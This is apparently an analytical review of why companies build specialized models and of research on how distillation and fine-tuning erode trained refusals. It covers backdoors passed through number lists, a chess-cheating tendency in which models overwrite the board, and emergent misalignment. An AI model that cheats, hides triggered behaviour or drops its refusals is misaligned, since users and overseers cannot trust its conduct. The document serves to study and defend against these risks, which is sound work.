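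The best model also differed by task. Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at legal drafting, while OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were better at complex pre-trial work. A single legal model could not match all of them, so Harvey decided to adapt other companies' models instead of building its own. AI labs' heavy spending on general reasoning improved those models at no extra development cost to Harvey.

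Harvey gave up its first system because general models had become better, and it built Tenet after they had become too expensive for the way its customers used them. Harvey could give up Tenet too if frontier models become cheaper or improve enough. It still uses them for some work. Anthropic told investors that Harvey needs Opus for its hardest tasks, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so.

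Marshall describes how PayPal switched to a smaller, faster model for an agent that helps people shop. Fine-tuning the model improved its accuracy, but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less. Ren Zhang, its head of AI product, said that fine-tuning needs a specialist team, which has to repeat the work whenever a new model arrives. PayPal has changed the model in one application "many times", so this was a recurring expense. The company did the fine-tuning in internal tests before the agent reached customers, so it lost some development time but did not have to withdraw a product.

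Companies have also abandoned open-weight models without training one. A respondent to a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) had built prototypes with Llama and DeepSeek but moved all production work to closed models because the open ones could not keep up.

### The cost of changing models

PayPal's experience is common. In October 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system during the past year but kept the surrounding application.

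Of those respondents, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, including 36% who said it took more than a month. Only 13% described it as close to a configuration change. The new model performed at least as well as the old one for 55%. The other 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the original model. Among everyone surveyed, about a third had been through a swap that took weeks, and about a fifth had to rework the application or switch back.

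A customer of a general model may be able to upgrade by changing one line of code, as assumed earlier, but prompts, tools and tests often depend on how a particular model behaves. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, told VentureBeat that a new model sometimes "just maybe acts differently" and that companies should test models and harnesses together.

Switching costs discourage a company from replacing the model it already uses. A switch that takes one engineer four weeks at $100 an hour costs $16,000, slightly more than the specialized model's net monthly saving in the earlier break-even example. A company using a general model has to add this to the cost of building a specialized one. Once the specialized model is running, the same expense makes it less attractive to return to a general model after a price cut.

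The owner of a specialized model also has to retrain it, as PayPal found, but can choose when, while a customer of a closed model may have to switch to a newer version when the supplier withdraws the old one. The danger for oversight is that owners put off retraining. An old derivative can then stay in service, with any safety faults it inherited, long after the developer of its base model has released a better version.

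VentureBeat did not ask why companies swapped models, whether the new model was cheaper or whether either model was specialized. The survey therefore measures how hard it is to change models in general. Moving to a custom model could be harder, because the company also has to train it, or easier, because the company can train it to fit the existing application.

### How far the 2025 surveys still apply

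Menlo Ventures reported in mid-2025 that switching models was relatively easy. Among 150 technical decision-makers, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, 11% had changed suppliers and 23% had done neither. But most of these changes were upgrades within one model family, which probably need less rework than a move to an unfamiliar model.

The same survey found that 13% of AI workloads used open models, down from 19% six months earlier. Customers mostly chose models for their performance, and when prices fell they moved to the best new model instead of saving money on an old one. Menlo's survey of 495 American business decision-makers that November put the open share at 11%. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning was still a niche technique and that companies bought 76% of their AI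 applications instead of building them, up from 53% in 2024.

Menlo discloses that it invests in Anthropic, which both surveys ranked first among business suppliers. The two open-model shares are also not quite comparable, because the 13% refers to use, while Menlo's later market shares approximate spending. Still, the direction of both results fits what Harvey did in 2025.

These findings are now dated. The open-weight share in Databricks' records reached 30.9% in November 2026, and large companies have reported substantial savings. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Pinterest now spends $8 on open models for work that used to cost $100 on a closed one. AT&T cut its AI bill by 56% and measured a 2% fall in quality, although its developers still use frontier models for complex coding. Both companies saved money by using open models, which are not necessarily specialized. Interest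 in training models has also grown. The co-chief executive of Ramp, the spending platform, told Bloomberg that training a model "made absolutely no sense a year ago" but was starting to make more sense.

### Privacy, speed and supply

A company may want its own model to protect sensitive data, even when the savings are small. Menlo's respondents could run open models in a private cloud or on their own premises, which keeps that data away from an outside lab. This matters to law firms, whose clients' documents are often privileged, and to the banks mentioned earlier. But a specialized model protects privacy only if the company also controls where it runs, because an inference provider that hosts the model still handles the data.

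Response time was a motive for C3 AI, Cursor and PayPal. In other cases, the location of the data also matters. Calix, a broadband technology company, plans to sell small models for narrow network tasks in 2027. In *Bigger AI models aren't always better* (Mills, 2026), its chief product officer says many faults can be diagnosed from data at one point in the network, so a small model nearby can handle them without sending everything to a central system. Customers have not yet tested his claim about the planned product.

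In 2026, the risk of losing access to another company's model became a stronger reason for companies to train their own. Palazzolo reports in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that developers had built applications on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was withdrawn soon after its release. In September, OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor after SpaceX bought Cursor, which already had its own model, Composer, to fall back on.

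A company that builds on an open-weight model can still depend on the model's developer. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* notes that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot. Harvey earns far more than that, so it may need Moonshot's consent if its service counts as selling access. But Moonshot cannot switch off weights that Harvey has already downloaded, which gives Harvey more security than a contract for a closed model would.

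The supply of the best closed models may also shrink. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If they did, other companies could not rent those models or distil from them. A specialized model would then compete only with the weaker models still on sale. The debate is too recent to explain Tenet, Thomson or Composer 2, but it gives other companies a reason to prepare an alternative.

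### What selected cases and self-reports leave out

Companies are much more likely to publish a success than a failure. Suppose 100 companies train their own models, 20 succeed and 80 give up. If half of the successes and 5% of the failures become public, readers will see 10 successes and 4 failures, although failure was four times as common. No one has published a count of attempts, so readers cannot work out a success rate from the cases above.

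The companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Harvey announced $550 million in new funding less than three weeks after Tenet, and Fireworks sells the training service that Harvey used. Thomson Reuters and Cursor sell products that run on their models. The companies' technical reports contain useful detail, including some unfavourable results, but the companies chose most of the tests. None of them split its customers evenly between a general model and its own for long enough to compare total costs, including staff.

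Surveys include companies that have nothing to announce, but a firm with one small experiment can count as much in the results as one that sends billions of tokens a day. Respondents may also not know which models they use. A law firm that subscribes to Harvey would correctly say that it bought its AI and trained nothing, even if Harvey used a derivative of Kimi K3 to process the firm's contracts.

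## Distillation experiments: whether trained refusals survive

The email company's student starts out as an open-weight model whose developer trained it to refuse harmful requests. The company then trains it on harmless emails. The student has little chance to learn refusals from its teacher, because customers' emails contain few requests that the teacher would refuse. Whether it keeps its original refusals has to be tested by experiment, and the results vary a lot between models.

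### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a few harmful training examples can remove a model's refusals, and that harmless examples sometimes weaken them too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists four later studies that found the same effect with harmless data.

Training can make a model less safe even when the data doesn't resemble harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on school mathematics problems. Both became substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples reduced safety more.

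Fine-tuning on some harmless examples weakens refusals far more than fine-tuning on others. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports tests on three models that take speech as input. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless recordings chosen because they were close to harmful ones, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from single digits to as much as 87%. This is a worst case, because the researchers selected the data, but a company whose customers write about medicines or fraud could assemble a similar set by accident.

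Researchers disagree about why further training weakens refusals. Some blame a few unusual training examples, and others blame overly aggressive training settings. Still others think safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, which makes it easy to undo. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism on the model's output side that produces refusals. That would also explain why refusals are often easy to restore. The audio study supports this view, since its models could still detect harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them.

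### Three teachers and three students

Budathoki and colleagues tested something close to the email company's plan, although their students also learned from the teacher's probabilities. They distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama into a 3-billion one, a 9-billion Gemma into a 2-billion one and a 7-billion Qwen into a 3-billion one. All three students had already had safety training. They were then trained on about 11,400 everyday instructions with reference answers.

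A chat model normally receives text with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Budathoki and colleagues trained each student once with these markers (the chat format) and once on plain text. They tested every student in the chat format on four sets of harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, on the two sets with the largest changes. The last column covers students trained on the same reference answers without a teacher.

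| Student and test | Before | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 | 28.7 |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 11.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 31.9 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.0 | 34.9 | 41.7 |

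On the other two tests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, distillation in the chat format raised the rate by 1.5 to 8.3 points. The same model can do well on one test and badly on another, so a company that ran only one could easily reach the wrong conclusion. Gemma's rate, for example, tripled on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, but rose by only eight points on HarmBench.

Some of the published figures look like misprints. After fine-tuning on plain text, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench is 28.7% in one table and 17.8% in another. The higher figure is identical to Llama's in the chat format, so it may be a copying mistake. Llama's rate on AdvBench after the same training is probably about 1% rather than the printed 0.0096%, since 5 of the 520 prompts is 0.0096 as a fraction.

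### Whether the chat format explains the damage

The last column of the table shows that Gemma and Qwen each lost about as many refusals on SORRY-Bench without a teacher as with one. For these two models, most of the loss seems to come from further training on harmless answers, which both distillation and ordinary fine-tuning involve.

Llama is the exception, because distillation hurt it much more on HarmBench than fine-tuning did, but this result is fragile. When Budathoki and colleagues trained with the reverse KL divergence instead of the forward one, Llama's rate was 26.6% in the chat format and 12.6% on plain text, almost the same as before training. An equal mix of the two formats gave 23.1%, lower than the 29.8% for plain text alone, although the paper concludes that mixing never does better than plain text.

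Budathoki and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the format of the student's training text. To check this, they varied the student's and the teacher's formats separately. These are the attack success rates for the tests with the largest losses:

| Format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| Chat for the student only | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| Chat for the teacher only | 11.4 | 16.9 |
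| Chat for both | 39.8 | 51.4 |
| Plain text for both | 29.8 | 19.2 |

Using the chat format for the student alone accounts for 2.3 of the 35.3 points lost for Gemma, so the student's format is probably not the main cause. The large losses appear only when both models use the same format.

It is also odd that a teacher with a different format protected Gemma, when training in the chat format without a teacher took its rate to 53.2%. In the mixed runs, half of the loss still trained the student on the same reference answers. The teacher's mismatched probabilities may have worked against those answers, so that the student learned less overall. The paper gives no task scores for the mixed runs, so this explanation is untested.

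The small Gemma may also have copied a teacher that had already lost many of its refusals. One table describes the teachers as fine-tuned, and their task scores are close to those of models trained on the same instructions. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Gemma in the chat format, its compliance rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 12.1% to 46.4%.

The paper suggests training on plain text and then deploying the model in the chat format. The student then keeps more of its refusals in the chat format, but it learns less. Gemma's task score rose from 22.4 to 23.6 with plain text and to 30.2 with the chat format. Part of the apparent protection comes from testing the student in a format it did not train on, since refusals are weaker when the test uses plain text. In that test, Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% to 41.0% after plain-text distillation. Qwen's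 rose from 44.9% to 57.7%, which was worse than the 54.1% after chat-format distillation.

Budathoki and colleagues also looked inside the models for a refusal direction. A model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction that separates the two:

r = (h_harmful − h_harmless) / ‖h_harmful − h_harmless‖

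The cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 1 if training leaves the direction unchanged. After plain-text distillation, it was at least 0.97 for all three models. After chat-format distillation, it fell to 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. Llama's direction moved least even though its HarmBench rate rose most, so the shift cannot explain the whole loss of refusals.

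A small intervention gives better evidence that the direction matters. The researchers added the original model's refusal direction to the plain-text students and tested them on 40 harmful prompts. Attack success fell from 15% to 5% for Llama, from 7.5% to zero for Gemma and from 12.5% to zero for Qwen.

### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

Many small reasoning models learned from the written reasoning of larger ones, especially the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that one such model, OpenThinker-7B, had a harmful-answer rate of 36.8%. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary chat model of the same family and size, was 14.5%. The researchers found that training on reasoning had weakened the refusals the Qwen models already had. They also observed that models that reasoned better tended to be less safe.

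Results for DeepSeek's own distilled models are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful answers 30.5% of the time in the same test, but it started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not the chat model. According to Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, only the 70-billion-parameter version in DeepSeek's family started from a chat model with safety training, so the smaller ones had few refusals before distillation. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares some of these models with chat models of the same size. The comparison can help a customer choose between them, but it does not measure how much safety distillation removed.

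The refusals these students do have can be shallow. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that, for some prompts, whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. Opening sentences with similar meanings consistently led to different decisions. The same sentences had similar effects on a Qwen student of the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the decision developed more gradually.

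### Learning refusals from a teacher

A student model cannot copy its teacher's refusals if its training data contains none. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that training a medical model only on a teacher's harmless answers broke its safety alignment. An obvious remedy is to add refusals to the training set.

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three student models on its answers. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts.

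| Student | Before | All of the teacher's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students became less safe after training on the full set, although Llama's increase was small enough to be due to chance. Larger models also became less safe, with the rate rising by 6.8 points for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and 8.4 points for a 13-billion-parameter Llama.

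The teacher's careful answers seem to have caused much of the drop in safety. An AI judge classed a third of them as borderline, for example because they discussed a sensitive subject without giving dangerous details. A small student may learn from such answers to discuss sensitive subjects, but not which details to leave out. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were before distillation, but Gemma still became less safe.

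Training on refusals also made the students worse at mathematics. When they were trained on simple refusals alone, Llama's score on school problems fell from 70.4% to 61.5% and Qwen's from 92.1% to 87.7%. Mixing in ordinary examples might have prevented this, but the training set contained only harmful prompts.

Pathmanathan and Huang trained students on the reasons for refusing as well as the refusals, using a method called deliberative alignment. The teacher, a reasoning model, receives a prompt and written safety policies, works out which policies apply, and then answers. A filter removes unsafe answers, and the student trains on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers, but not the policies. The experiment paired seven teachers with six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows attack success for three of the students on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 test prompts.

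| Teacher | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 48.1% | 18.7% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 11.6% | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14.0% | 44.1% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 13.7% | 47.3% | 19.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 37.6% | 20.4% | 54.2% |

Most pairings made the student safer, some by a lot. But the small Llama became much less safe with the 14- and 70-billion-parameter teachers, and QwQ-32B made the largest student less safe. A company could not have predicted these failures from the teacher's size or from how safely the teacher answered. Choosing a teacher from the same family does not help either, since the best and worst teachers for the small Llama were both based on Llama.

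The teacher that produces the safest student could be the wrong one for the company's work. The 14-billion-parameter student solved 77% of school mathematics problems after learning from the 8-billion-parameter teacher. It solved 87% after learning from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but was less safe. With a teacher of only 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 44%.

Pathmanathan and Huang noticed that students which gave an unsafe answer often gave safe ones when asked again. The activations for unsafe answers also tended to resemble the original student's. The researchers therefore had the student write eight answers and chose the one whose activations were least like the original student's. This reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% relative to its previous level, depending on the test, while mathematics scores fell by about 8%. It also makes each request up to eight times as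 expensive. A small model at a tenth of the large one's price would then cost up to 80% as much as the large one, which would remove most of the saving that justified distillation.

Safety training can fail to carry over to new situations even without distillation. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training older Claude models on cases like those in a safety test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better, and the model's own misbehaviour on a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. But that December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". If so, a student may start with few dependable refusals outside the situations its developer trained for.

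### Restoring refusals after training

A company that still has the original open-weight model can use it as a safety teacher. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes ROPD, a method with two teachers. The student learns to match the probabilities of the original aligned model on harmful prompts. To keep the new skill, it learns to match the fine-tuned model on examples of the company's task. Despite the paper's title, the published algorithm compares the models on stored examples and has no step in which the student writes its own answers.

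Guo and colleagues simulated an attacker by training models on 1,500 harmful examples along with a useful task, such as writing database queries, and then tested whether ROPD could repair them. This is a harsher starting point than harmless distillation, but the damage has a different cause, so success does not guarantee that ROPD would work on the email company's model. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the repair needed only 1,250 task examples, 250 harmful ones and about 15 minutes of training.

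The email company could use ROPD because its student started from an aligned model. The method would not work in the same way for most of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had no aligned original to copy.

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, make a smaller correction. They first add the refusal direction to a model's activations, which produces a teacher that refuses everything, including harmless requests. They then find the 50 tokens that this change makes much more likely, such as "sorry" and "illegal". The student writes answers to 100 harmful prompts, and training compares it with the teacher only on those 50 tokens:

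L = Σ p_s(v) · ln( p_s(v) / p_t(v) ), summed over the 50 safety tokens v

Here p_s and p_t are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for a token. Leaving the rest of the vocabulary out of the loss is meant to protect the model's other abilities. The choice of tokens is critical. When Li and colleagues selected them from the ordinary model's answers instead of the teacher's, the list consisted mostly of line breaks, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama's compliance with JailbreakBench requests rose from 1% to 75%.

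Li and colleagues tested SafeSteer only on models that already refused most harmful requests, not on a student that had lost its refusals through distillation. The method also needs a usable refusal direction in the model, and chat-format distillation had shifted that direction considerably in Gemma and Qwen. The company could perhaps take the direction from the original model, as Budathoki and colleagues did in their small intervention.

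Other repairs have improved the safety of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trains a model on its own safe answers, so the model doesn't have to copy a teacher whose style may not suit it. For an 8-billion-parameter student, a rival method, STAR-1, gave better safety scores, but ThinkSafe preserved more of the reasoning ability. *COSMO-RL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning nearly eliminated harmful answers on HarmBench in the 70-billion-parameter distilled model.

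| Repair | Models | Harmful answers, before and after | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROPD | Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained on harmful examples | 62–63% to 2–8% | Accuracy on database queries almost unchanged |
| SafeSteer | Four aligned models of 3 to 8 billion | 2.9–5.3% to 0.9–4.1% | Average score changed by between −0.8 and +0.3 points |
| ThinkSafe | DeepSeek-R1 student of 1.5 billion | 50.2% to 42.2%, on an average that also counts needless refusals | Reasoning score rose from 53.8% to 57.3% |
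| COSMO-RL | DeepSeek-R1 student of 70 billion | 21.8% to 0.5% | Mixed |

The percentages come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The ROPD row covers models that Guo and colleagues attacked, repaired and tested in the usual chat format.

### What refusal benchmarks miss

A repaired model can pass a test in one format and fail it in another. After repair with ROPD, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 2.4% of prompts in the chat format but 19.7% in plain text. The original model's plain-text rate was already 18.6% before any attack, so ROPD had restored the original's behaviour, including a weakness that would not show up in a chat-format test. Guo and colleagues instead see the higher plain-text rate as a limit of the repair.

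Testing each prompt once can also understate the risk. If a student complies with a request one time in ten, a user who tries it eight times has a 57% chance of getting an answer. This matters for distilled students because, as Pathmanathan and Huang found, the same model often gives both safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt.

A model can have a low attack success rate and still be unusable. The SafeSteer teacher scores close to zero on every test because it refuses everything. Nonsensical answers can also keep the rate low. When Budathoki and colleagues removed Llama's refusal direction, its attack success rate fell from 35% to 20%, but 9 of the 40 answers had become repetitive or irrelevant. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Llama gave fewer safe answers after training, mostly because the judge classed more of its answers as invalid, which did not raise its unsafe rate.

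The email company would therefore need to include harmless requests in its test and read some of the answers. It would also have to test the version it deploys, since quantizing or pruning the model afterwards changes the parameters again.

Even a thorough refusal test covers only openly harmful requests. If the company's model drafts replies to customers, it is more likely to fail by promising a refund that the customer is not owed or by revealing another customer's details, and either can happen without a harmful request. A refusal test might also miss hidden traits that a student model picks up from its teacher, or broader misbehaviour that begins after training on a narrow task.

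## Transfer experiments: which other traits and abilities reach the student

The email company can read the answers it buys from the frontier model and delete any that look wrong, but this only helps with traits that show in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

### Subliminal learning

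In the standard experiment, researchers use a system prompt (standing instructions) to tell a teacher model that, for example, it loves owls. The teacher then continues thousands of lists of random numbers, and a filter deletes everything except numbers and separators. The researchers train a student, a fresh copy of the original model without the system prompt, on these lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. They train a control student on lists that the same model produced without the system prompt.

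Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated this with 10,000 lists per teacher and tested preferences for actors and politicians as well as animals. In an extreme case, a Qwen2.5-7B student whose teacher preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma-3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. Even in Qwen, students whose teachers loved dogs, tigers or elephants named those animals less often than the controls did.

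Inspecting the lists would not have revealed the teacher's bias. A simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's lists from the control lists scored 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why the effect occurs when teacher and student start as the same model. A simplified version takes two lines. Training shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ_T. This changes its outputs on the number prompts by about J·Δ_T, where J records how sensitive each output is to each parameter. One small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's then shifts the student by

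Δ_S = η·Jᵀ·J·Δ_T

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between the two shifts is

Δ_T·Δ_S = η·‖J·Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The same parameters produce the number lists and the answers about animals, so imitating the lists can also change the student's favourite animal. The result does not give the size of the change. If the student starts from different parameters, it has a different J and the guarantee no longer holds.

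Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared start matters, using thousands of training runs on small models. They counted the runs in which the student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. These are the results for the Pythia family, mostly at 160 million parameters:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
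|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (160 and 410 million) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore does not require a shared start, but it is usually far weaker without one. One exception was a run with different starting parameters and data order, which reached 61 points.

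Hidden transfer through unrelated data is probably a small risk for the email company, because its teacher and student come from different developers. The risk is greater when derivatives of the same open-weight model train on each other's outputs, or when a developer distils several specialists back into the base model they came from. A company that buys training data often cannot tell whether it faces this greater risk, because it may not know which model generated the data.

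### Skills, hidden triggers and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complicated than a fondness for owls, which is harmless and which a developer could produce with a one-line prompt. They trained a Qwen model to count letters and then had it answer everyday instructions unrelated to spelling. A student that started from the same Qwen model and trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

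Another teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Its students were trained only on number lists, yet they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. A behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger is called a backdoor, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find the backdoor.

The most worrying experiment set the model against a chess program it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. The researchers steered the teacher towards cheating by adding a fixed vector to its activations, and trained three students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for the control students. Each student played only 64 games, but all three tried to cheat in at least half of them.

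The chess result and the main French result relied on the teacher's token probabilities. With text alone, the French backdoor needed 50 times as many number lists and peaked at 17.0%. A company that buys only text from a closed model is therefore less exposed to this kind of transfer than one that can read the probabilities.

On-policy distillation does need the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had the student write text that didn't mention the animal, and the teacher only scored it. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that broader misalignment also passes to a student this way. Filtering the teacher's text can't prevent this, because the student writes all the text used in training.

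It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on the training settings. An untrained Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on lists from a teacher that favoured wolves, the rate was 50.4% with a rank-32 adapter but 10.3% at rank 512, and with full training the effect disappeared. The rate also fell to 12.9% when they removed the system prompt used in training. But Tang and colleagues got the effect with full training of a small Pythia model, so it doesn't occur only with adapters. Because the effect can depend on the prompt, a student could pass a test under one system prompt and still show the trait under the one its owner uses.

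Researchers also disagree about what carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that the student copies a single direction in the teacher's activations, one partly specific to each model. That explanation fits the results for simple preferences, but the best single direction Dubiński and colleagues could find raised letter counting only to 48.8%. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, which would make it simple to clean training data. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the effect survived in Pythia. Shuffling is not a dependable safeguard if frequencies alone can carry a preference.

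### Emergent misalignment

The other hidden risk comes from the content of the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes the user had not asked for. The model then showed what they called emergent misalignment, misbehaving on questions unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

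The best-known rate from that work, 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked after seeing interesting answers. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open-weight models twice on the insecure code and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became clearly more misaligned both times. On a ten-point alignment scale, DeepSeek lost 3.7 points on average and Qwen lost 1.1, while GPT-4o lost 2.4. Three other models were affected in one run. The effect grew with model size, and no model below 200 billion parameters showed it consistently.

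This would be reassuring for owners of small models, but it seems to hold only for insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became more misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, then trained eight models on 13 flawed datasets and found no clear link with size. They tested eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. For each kind they calculated

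Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of answers that show the misbehaviour. If that share rises from 10% to 55%, Δ is 0.5. The table gives each model's average.

| Model | Average Δ | Change in ability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
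| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since a less capable model also gives bad answers. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B, the model behind Harvey's search prototype, may not mean it is safe to fine-tune. The training may have had less effect on it because, in 48 of its 64 layers, the adapters left the part that combines information across tokens unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once per dataset, so another run could change the ranking.

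Unlike most subliminal learning, emergent misalignment does not require a shared base model. The same datasets affected models from several developers, so the problem is in the text itself.

Training material that causes misalignment can look like ordinary business content. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect with wrong answers in eight fields, including law, health and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder for a company to spot. Very large models are affected too. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code made Qwen3.5-397B,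 the model that Thomson Reuters started from, less aligned.

### Explanations and remedies

There are several competing explanations. One is that the model already contains something like a villainous character, which narrow bad examples strengthen. Another is that the model infers a bad intention from the examples and applies it elsewhere. Other explanations involve the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation is based on different models and data, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

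Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to too much training. Their models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping early often prevented this. In five of the seven affected runs, an earlier version of the model had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet misaligned. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions are not available, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Early stopping worked less well for the medical advice, where misalignment appeared before the models had learned the task.

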